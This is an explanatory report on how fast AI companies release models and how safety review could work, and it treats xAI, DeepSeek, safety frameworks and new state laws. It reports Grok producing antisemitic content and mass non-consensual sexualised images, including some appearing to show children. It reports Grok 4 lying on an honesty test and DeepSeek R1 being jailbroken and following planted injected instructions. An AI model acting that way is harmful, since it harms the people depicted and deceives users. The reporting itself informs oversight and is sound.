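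Musk could also settle most arguments himself. xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. After leaving his government post in May 2025, Musk was constantly at xAI's offices and promoted a new measure of success, the number of seconds people spent talking to Grok, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. Their sources were mostly former employees of X and xAI, some anonymous, but the reporters also obtained internal documents.

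### Repeated faults in Grok's instructions

In February 2025 Grok briefly refused to use sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had changed the chatbot's standing instructions without approval. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, and xAI again blamed an unauthorised change. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that xAI promised to stop employees from changing the instructions without permission, to publish the instructions and to monitor Grok constantly. Users of X were the first to notice both problems.

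The new controls did not prevent a worse failure in July, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI attributed this to an update late on 7 July that had accidentally restored some old instructions, not to a rogue employee as before. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. In May xAI had restricted who could change Grok's instructions, but evidently nobody tested this update well enough before it reached the public. Testing it on a few hundred recent posts might have revealed the problem.

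Musk gave a different explanation. He first said that Grok had been too willing to do what users asked. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem by changing the instructions, but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model (Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*). Willison (2025) quotes the developer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change of instructions would not make other companies' models racist. Both explanations may be true, since the old instructions could have triggered a fault in a poorly protected model. But xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after it had disabled the chatbot, which was hardly enough time to find out whether the new model had the same weakness.

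### The late report on Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Like Google, it had signed the Seoul commitments on openness, as Fortune (2025) pointed out a week after the launch. The report, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), is dated 20 August.

Without its safeguards, the developer version of Grok 4 scored 60% on a set of text questions about practical virology, and the public version scored 71%. Human experts scored 22%. xAI added filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons. It also tested the model with thousands of requests, in several languages, for help with serious crimes. Grok 4 answered at most 1% of them, even when the testers used jailbreaks, but it carried out 14% of harmful tasks when it could use tools.

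These figures describe the product in August. xAI attributes much of the improvement to instructions telling the model to refuse harmful requests. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that the company apparently added such instructions only in late August. The card therefore can't show how safe Grok 4 was for its first users.

The same critique examines xAI's numerical conditions for releasing a model, which few companies publish. A model can be released only if it answers fewer than one in 20 forbidden requests and lies on fewer than half the questions in a test called MASK. MASK compares what a model says when lying would be useful with what it says it believes when asked separately. Grok 4 lied 43% of the time and so passed. A threshold this high gives reviewers little reason to stop a release, even though xAI says it aims for "truth-seeking"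 AI.

xAI has published more since then. xAI (2025) issued a new safety framework in December to comply with California's law, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The habit of releasing first continued, though. Forkast reported that Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026 with no safety documentation. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* does exist, so the company must have published it later or made it hard to find.

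### The sexualised images

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tool into X, which let anyone with an account alter a photograph by describing the change. Users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did so in public replies. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

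X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could create illegal images of children or celebrities, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. X's filters mostly compared uploads with a database of known abuse images, so they could not recognise new ones. Staff at X struggled to find out which xAI team to tell. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people. In early December, the month of the launch, three senior employees responsible for safety and the model's behaviour announced that they were leaving.

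Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco* that the company first responded to reporters with "legacy media lies". X then said it would punish users who asked for illegal content. Musk said he knew of no naked images of children made by Grok, and that Grok would refuse illegal requests unless somebody hacked its prompts. Occasional hacking cannot explain millions of images in 11 days. One worker on the image generator estimated that it had been granting about 90% of requests to undress people since the spring.

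In January X restricted image generation to paying users and then, in places where such images are illegal, blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. If engineers could add that block within weeks of the launch, they could probably have added it beforehand. The release was a clear false approval, and adding the safeguard first need not have delayed it for long. The launch did bring in customers, with average daily downloads of the Grok app 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period of December.

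### Regulators and the move into SpaceX

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties Ofcom was examining, including the duty to reassess risks before making any significant change to a service. British law therefore requires part of a release review even from companies that have none of their own. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission and California's attorney general also opened investigations.

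Regulators have been slow to impose penalties. In October 2026 Ofcom had gathered its evidence but not reached a provisional decision, and gaps in the law limited its powers over the separate Grok app. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December either. That day, Vergnolle (2026) observed in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU had assessed Grok. One of them had rated the spread of child abuse images a low risk. The EU did fine X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, but that was in December 2025, before the image investigation began (Infokava, *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*).

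The launch still led Indonesia and Malaysia to block Grok for a time in January. SpaceX later warned investors that inquiries into sexually abusive AI images could shut it out of markets, as had happened before, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). It had set aside $530 million for possible legal losses, partly because of complaints about the images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*.

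Joining a much larger company did not make xAI noticeably more cautious at first. Nine days after the purchase, Musk reorganised it into four areas: the Grok chatbot, coding, video, and software run by AI agents. He told staff, "What matters is velocity and acceleration," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). That week xAI lost Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who had led research and safety (Nolan, *X-odus*, 2026). By the end of March all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left. Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it (Fortune, 2026).

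After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs. The company, now called SpaceXAI, also stopped British users from making pornographic images with Grok and having sexually explicit conversations with its companion chatbots. Ofcom had pressed for these restrictions. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* adds that Reuters had found Grok still making sexualised images of people after users told it the subjects had not consented.

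### DeepSeek's small team

DeepSeek released its first model, for writing code, within months of its founding. It released V3, a large general model, on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, 25 days later. Anyone could download R1, which roughly matched o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had first shown in September 2024. By the end of January, DeepSeek's app was the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia had lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

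Liang described an unusually flat organisation to the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in July 2024. He said that researchers chose their own problems, formed teams by persuading colleagues to join them, and could use the company's chips without asking permission. He gave the example of a method for reducing the memory a model needs to handle long texts, which began as one young researcher's idea and took a team months to make work. This is the founder's account, and it concerns research rather than release, so it doesn't show who could have stopped R1's release. Eric's team at Amazon, by contrast, waited weeks for access to data.

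DeepSeek also had money and chips before it had a product. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips of another type and put the cost at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. xAI's first Colossus cluster had 100,000 chips, but DeepSeek's example shows that a fast release does not require that many.

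### What testers found in R1

DeepSeek's January paper on R1 reported scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. It mentioned some safety training but gave no safety test results, so outsiders published the first ones.

In *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* (2025), Kassianik and Karbasi of the technology company Cisco tested DeepSeek's model on 50 random requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts. They used a program to search for wordings that would get past the model's safeguards, and succeeded with all 50 requests. Allowing for the small sample, the true success rate was very probably above 94%. The same attack worked 26% of the time on an early version of o1 but 96% of the time on Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, so weak safeguards were not limited to small companies.

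In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a larger evaluation. With a common jailbreak, an updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were also 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. The US government wants American companies to beat Chinese ones, but Cisco's earlier result makes the centre's finding easier to believe.

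DeepSeek published its own safety tests that month, with the version of the R1 paper that appeared in the journal *Nature*. The company rated R1's safety as moderate, similar to that of an early version of GPT-4o, and considerably better with the filter it uses on its own service. People who download the weights don't get that filter. DeepSeek published the results eight months after releasing the model, when it could no longer recall the weights people had downloaded.

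DeepSeek had neglected ordinary security as well. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open one of its databases, which held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations. DeepSeek closed the database quickly after Wiz reported it. Even a brief review before launch should have caught the exposure.

### Alibaba and Baidu

Alibaba has well over 100,000 employees but released its reasoning models soon after DeepSeek did, which suggests that size alone does not make a company slow. DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model on 20 November 2024, and Alibaba released a preview of its own, QwQ, about a week later. The finished QwQ model came out in early March 2025, just over six weeks after DeepSeek's R1. Alibaba also published the weights. Its large cloud business can earn money when developers run free models on its computers.

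Baidu, China's main search company, fits the size argument better, at least for reasoning models. It released its first reasoning model, Ernie X1, on 16 March 2025, eight weeks after R1. Baidu had charged for its best chatbot, and its chief executive had argued against giving models away. After DeepSeek's success, it made the chatbot free and published the weights of some models. Baidu seems more likely to have been protecting revenue than waiting for safety reviewers.

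Baidu presented its first chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023, before DeepSeek existed, but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, after the government had approved it. Regulators cleared several start-ups, including Baichuan and Zhipu, at the same time. Since large and small companies needed the same permission, part of Baidu's five-and-a-half-month delay was due to regulation, not its size.

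### Where the speed came from

xAI and DeepSeek needed few approvals to release a model or product. This helps to explain why xAI could put an image editor on X despite its staff's warnings, and why both companies released models before publishing safety results. It doesn't explain how they built good models so quickly, which also required skilled researchers. Both companies benefited from arriving late, because the basic design of language models was public and OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, although it kept its training method secret.

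DeepSeek may have borrowed more directly from another company's work. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used answers from OpenAI's models for training. DeepSeek replied in the *Nature* paper that it had not done so deliberately, but that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Either way, a follower can save development time that the first company needed.

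Concentrated authority probably mattered to both companies, in different ways. Musk intervened in the product and pushed for speed. Liang, by his own account, mostly left researchers alone, but he could pay for years of work without satisfying outside investors. Neither arrangement guarantees a fast release. Despite having few managers, DeepSeek postponed R2, the planned successor to R1, during development. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had been unable to train R2 on chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei.

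xAI and DeepSeek are also a misleading sample of small labs, because people study them for having succeeded. Suppose 100 start-ups each have a 5% chance of producing a leading model within two years, and ten large companies each have a 50% chance. On average, five of each would succeed. Someone who compared the five successful start-ups with all ten large companies would conclude that small labs are always fast and large ones only half the time, although each large company was ten times as likely to succeed.

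Large companies remain visible when they release late, as Apple did with Siri, but small ones that fall behind tend to disappear. Inflection AI, a well-funded American start-up, released its chatbot Pi in May 2023, and less than a year later Microsoft hired most of its staff. In China, 01.AI had stopped training the largest models by early 2025. Character.AI, which released quickly, declared bankruptcy in October 2026, although it expects its service to continue under a new owner. A fair test of whether small labs are faster would cover every lab that set out to build a leading model in a given year, including those that never released one.

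## Ways to test without delaying every release

A well-known company with thousands of staff can't do without reviewers as easily as xAI or DeepSeek did. But it can choose which releases wait for review, limit the harm an unreviewed experiment could do, and decide who settles disagreements.

### Sorting releases by risk

The simplest change is to let low-risk proposals skip the reviewers. The company sets written criteria for low risk, such as collecting no new data and giving the product no new abilities. A team whose proposal meets the criteria takes a standard set of precautions and launches, while all other proposals go to the reviewers. Meta's automated risk reviews work roughly like this.

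Suppose a review team can handle 10 proposals a week and receives 9. By the queueing formula used earlier, the average proposal takes a week. If 4 low-risk proposals a week go through pre-approved rules instead, the team receives 5, and the average falls to one working day. To get the same average by hiring, the company would need enough reviewers to handle 14 proposals a week, 40% more.

| Low-risk proposals that skip review each week | Average time for the others | Average number waiting or under review |
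|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 week | 9 |
| 1 | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 2 | 0.33 weeks | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 weeks | 1 |

Now suppose that each week of waiting costs the company $10,000 per proposal. Letting 4 proposals a week skip review cuts the number waiting from 9 to 1, which saves $80,000 a week, or about $4.2 million a year. In that year, 208 proposals skip review. If just one of them is high-risk and does $5 million of harm that the reviewers would have prevented, the company loses more than it saved, even though it classified more than 99% of the exempt proposals correctly.

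The table also suggests that a company should limit this danger by exempting only the few clearest cases. Exempting just the safest proposal each week saves $50,000, well over half of the full gain, with a quarter as many chances of a mistake. Going from two exemptions to four saves only about $13,000 more and doubles the number of unreviewed launches.

Because product teams want to launch, somebody outside the team should classify each proposal or check a random sample of the team's own classifications afterwards. Even an honest reviewer can miss a problem that arises only when changes are combined, as happened with the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

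### Experiments within fixed limits

Sorting helps teams that are ready to launch, but a team may need permission even to try an idea. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who often speaks to company boards about AI, asks in *How Large Companies Can Move Fast in AI* how engineers can learn what customers want if five vice presidents must approve a rough first version. If each vice president independently approved 90% of good proposals, only about 59% would get all five approvals.

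Ng proposes a sandbox, a set of written limits within which a small team can experiment without asking for permission. The team might test only on employees and on outsiders who have signed a confidentiality agreement. It might have no access to sensitive information, launch only under a new brand not directly tied to the company, and work within a fixed computing budget. If a prototype does well, the company then pays to make it secure, reliable and suitable for its brand. Ng expects teams to discard dozens or hundreds of prototypes for every one or two that succeed, so most of them never need a review.

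In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, a sandbox reduces the loss from a bad release, and when that loss is small, one person's approval is enough. If Google had required only one approval for sandbox tests, Meena's team could have let a few outside researchers try the chatbot in 2020 without a decision by the company's leaders.

Ng gives no figures showing that sandboxes work, and the restrictions on them leave some gaps. A new brand protects the company's reputation but not the people who use the product. Employees are adults who know they are testing something, so their reactions are weak evidence of how a lonely teenager would use a companion chatbot. A ban on sensitive data would also have ruled out the tests that Apple's new Siri most needed, since its main features depended on people's messages and emails. Synthetic messages would have been a partial substitute.

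Written limits are also not enough for AI agents that can act on their own, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. A sandbox for these agents needs technical barriers as well as rules for staff.

A sandbox may also postpone the approval delay rather than remove it, if the same five vice presidents have to agree before a product leaves. They will at least have test results to look at by then.

### Releasing in stages

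A staged release replaces one large decision with several smaller ones. Before each stage, the company should decide how many people will get access and for how long, what it will measure, and which results would stop the rollout. Reviewers can approve the first stage on less evidence than a full launch would require, because fewer people are at risk. The limited stages can last days, as with Gemini 4 Argon, or most of a year, as with Alexa+.

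The number of people in a stage determines which faults it can reveal. A fault that affects one user in 100,000 each week has a 2% chance of appearing even once in a two-week trial with 1,000 users. With 10,000 users the chance is 18%, and with 100,000 it is 86%. A small trial can find common faults, but the company may discover rare ones only after a wide release, so it also needs a quick way to withdraw the product. Adding users would not help a short trial detect a harm that develops slowly, such as attachment to a chatbot.

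A trial restricted to trusted people also reveals little about deliberate misuse. The company has to act on the problems a trial does reveal. Microsoft, for example, failed to act on complaints from India about its Bing chatbot.

### Setting the conditions and choosing who decides

Reviewers can argue for weeks over a test result if they haven't agreed what counts as good enough. A company can avoid this by setting the test, the passing score and the consequences of passing or failing before anyone sees the results. It might decide, for example, that a home assistant can launch if it carries out the wrong command less than once in 1,000 attempts. This saves time only if a pass leads to a launch without another round of meetings; otherwise, the test is just an extra step before release.

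Choosing the passing score is hard. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most risk management standards for AI date from before frontier models and cover systems built for narrow tasks, so companies have little to copy. xAI's limit for dishonesty was very loose, while Amazon's near-zero target for Alexa's hallucinations may have been too strict. A company can also relax its conditions when a launch is near, as Anthropic did with its security standard. If companies published every change with a reason, outsiders could at least see when conditions were relaxed.

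Some decisions will always need judgement, and if everyone has to agree, one hesitant manager can hold up a product indefinitely. A company can instead name one executive who must decide by a set date, and treat everyone else as an adviser. That executive may be too keen to launch, so the company also needs a safety reviewer who doesn't report to them and whose objection has a defined effect.

The objection could be a veto, or it could send the decision to a third party such as a committee of the board. With the approval rates used earlier, referral gives the same results as a two-out-of-three majority. The committee would meet for only about 23% of proposals, because the executive and the reviewer would agree on the rest. A veto blocks more releases, good and bad, and becomes the better choice once a bad release loses more than about five times what a good one gains. A company could therefore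 use referral for ordinary products and a veto for models that might help someone build a weapon.

Either arrangement fails if the reviewer's independence is only formal. A reviewer whose budget and promotion depend on the executive will probably object less often.

### A separate unit for new products

A company can also give a new product its own staff, budget and reviewers, under a manager who reports directly to the chief executive. This can speed up development as well as approval. The new team doesn't have to fit into an established product's structure or compete with that product for engineers. Meta's TBD Lab released Muse Spark less than a year after Meta founded its new AI division.

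A separate team works best for a product that can stand alone, such as a chatbot. Alexa and Siri had to control existing devices and apps, so a separate team would soon have needed help from the divisions it was meant to avoid. Separate teams can also duplicate one another's work and lose touch with people who know about the risks, as xAI did with X's safety staff.

### What companies have put in writing

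*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. It scores each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four areas, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. One or two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

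The overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve would have scored 54%. The table gives the results for the eight companies best known for their own AI models or chips. Risk ownership means the framework makes particular people responsible for particular risks.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Release decisions | Risk ownership |
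|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 75% | 25% or less |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 75% | 25% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 50% or more | 25% or less |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 75% | 25% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% | 25% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 50% or more | 50% |

Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to release a model. But all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk is acceptable, and many used words like "severe" without specifying how to measure them. Most companies had therefore described a procedure for deciding without saying what result would stop a release.

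Company size does not explain the differences in governance scores well. The large technology companies in the table scored between 12% and 25%. Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher than all of them, but xAI scored 16%, and two smaller specialists, Magic and Cohere, scored 10% and 7%. The large companies' low scores are surprising because they have long experience of audits and board committees. Stelling and colleagues suggest that they may not have carried this experience over into their AI frameworks, or may face different pressure to write things down. Microsoft, which refers to its existing internal audit, scored highest on the internal audit criterion, but only 50%.

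Governance also had the widest gap between the typical company (20%) and the best available practice (75%). Much of that practice already exists in banking and aviation. Naming who is responsible for a risk requires no new research and doesn't have to delay a launch, whereas finding a reliable way to measure an AI model's danger may take years.

None of this shows how the companies behave, because Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks and scored whether a commitment was present, not whether it was a good one. Google scored 12% for governance partly because its framework is vaguely worded, since it has described its launch forums elsewhere. A score can also be too high, as may be the case for xAI, which scored 75% for promising to publish its risk assessments but had released Grok 4 without a model card. Several of the researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped the Emirati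 company G42 write its framework, and that framework came third.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks. Seven experts graded nine companies using evidence the institute gathered up to 3 June on 37 indicators, including test results, incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, scored 0.88 and 0.87. xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and the French company Mistral (0.33) got failing grades.

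Google scored well above Meta in this index but slightly below it in the study of frameworks, presumably because testing and research count towards the index score. Anthropic and OpenAI ranked highest in both. Small companies again appear at the top and the bottom, and Alibaba did not get a good grade despite its size. The index doesn't cover Microsoft, Amazon or Apple, so it is a poor basis for comparing large companies with small ones in general.

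Judging by the experts' recommendations, final authority is often unclear. They recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release against senior executives' wishes. They found no procedure at xAI that linked a breach of its thresholds to a release decision. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say about themselves, and that reviewers may mistake poor disclosure for poor practice. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey.

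### Which legal duties depend on size

State laws are making some of these voluntary documents mandatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*).

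Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short report by the time it releases a new model, including details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or warn the appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models that their staff use.

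New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It originally defined large developers by computing power, but an amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). The amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. As in California, all frontier developers must publish a report on each new model, but only large ones must publish a framework (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). New York gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

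Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls it the first state law to require this.

The revenue test would have exempted OpenAI from the heavier duties when it launched ChatGPT, since the company expected less than $30 million in revenue that year. The test does not exempt a small laboratory inside a large group, because California also counts the revenue of affiliated companies. A large company therefore can't avoid the law by setting up a separate unit for new products, but it could buy a model instead of developing one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use or host other developers'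 models are not frontier developers in New York. Microsoft would have been outside such a law when it put OpenAI's model into Bing.

The computing threshold leaves a larger gap, because DeepSeek almost certainly used far fewer than 10^26 operations to train V3, the model it built R1 on. California's legislature recognised that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future, and the law requires a yearly review of its definitions from 2027.

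These laws should add little delay for companies that already publish system cards on time. California accepts a system card as the required report, and its legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. The laws make more difference to companies that release first and document later. For a model above the threshold, a delay like Google's three weeks for the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card or xAI's six weeks for the Grok 4 model card would now probably violate California's law. Calling a public version experimental would probably not help, because the law exempts access only if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

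Even then, the company would only have to finish its report sooner or release the model a little later. California's law sets no minimum time for testing and no score that a model must reach. Stelling and colleagues put the law's maximum fine at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so a company racing to release a model might prefer to pay.

Requiring companies to follow their published frameworks could encourage them to make vaguer promises, because they can be fined for breaking specific ones. California partly guards against this by requiring large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days.

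### The auditors due by the end of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

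In early December the companies agreed on the dates set out in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee, in the words of the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

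Size did not determine who signed. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the September event but did not sign. Zuckerberg, who heads one of the companies under audit, reportedly wrote the terms.

How much new work the accord creates depends on the company. Anthropic had already promised in its framework to have an outside review about once a year, though only of whether staff had followed the procedures. OpenAI's framework already required outside checks of the company's security, and OpenAI also had a board committee that could reverse a release decision. The frameworks of Google, Meta and xAI barely mentioned outside review, so an auditor may be new for them, unless they already had unpublished arrangements.

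The auditors are unlikely to delay releases in the near future. The companies have to hire them by a certain date, but there is no deadline for finishing an audit, and the published terms don't require a launch to wait for one. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company can therefore choose an auditor it finds convenient. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read included a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

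An auditor could check whether a company follows its own rules without delaying any particular model, by comparing the written conditions for a sample of past releases with the test results and final decisions. Neither set of ratings can show this. But if an auditor had to approve every launch, and each audit took the 20 business days that the European code recommends for most outside evaluations, a company releasing a model every two months would spend nearly half its time waiting, unless the audit ran alongside its other tests.
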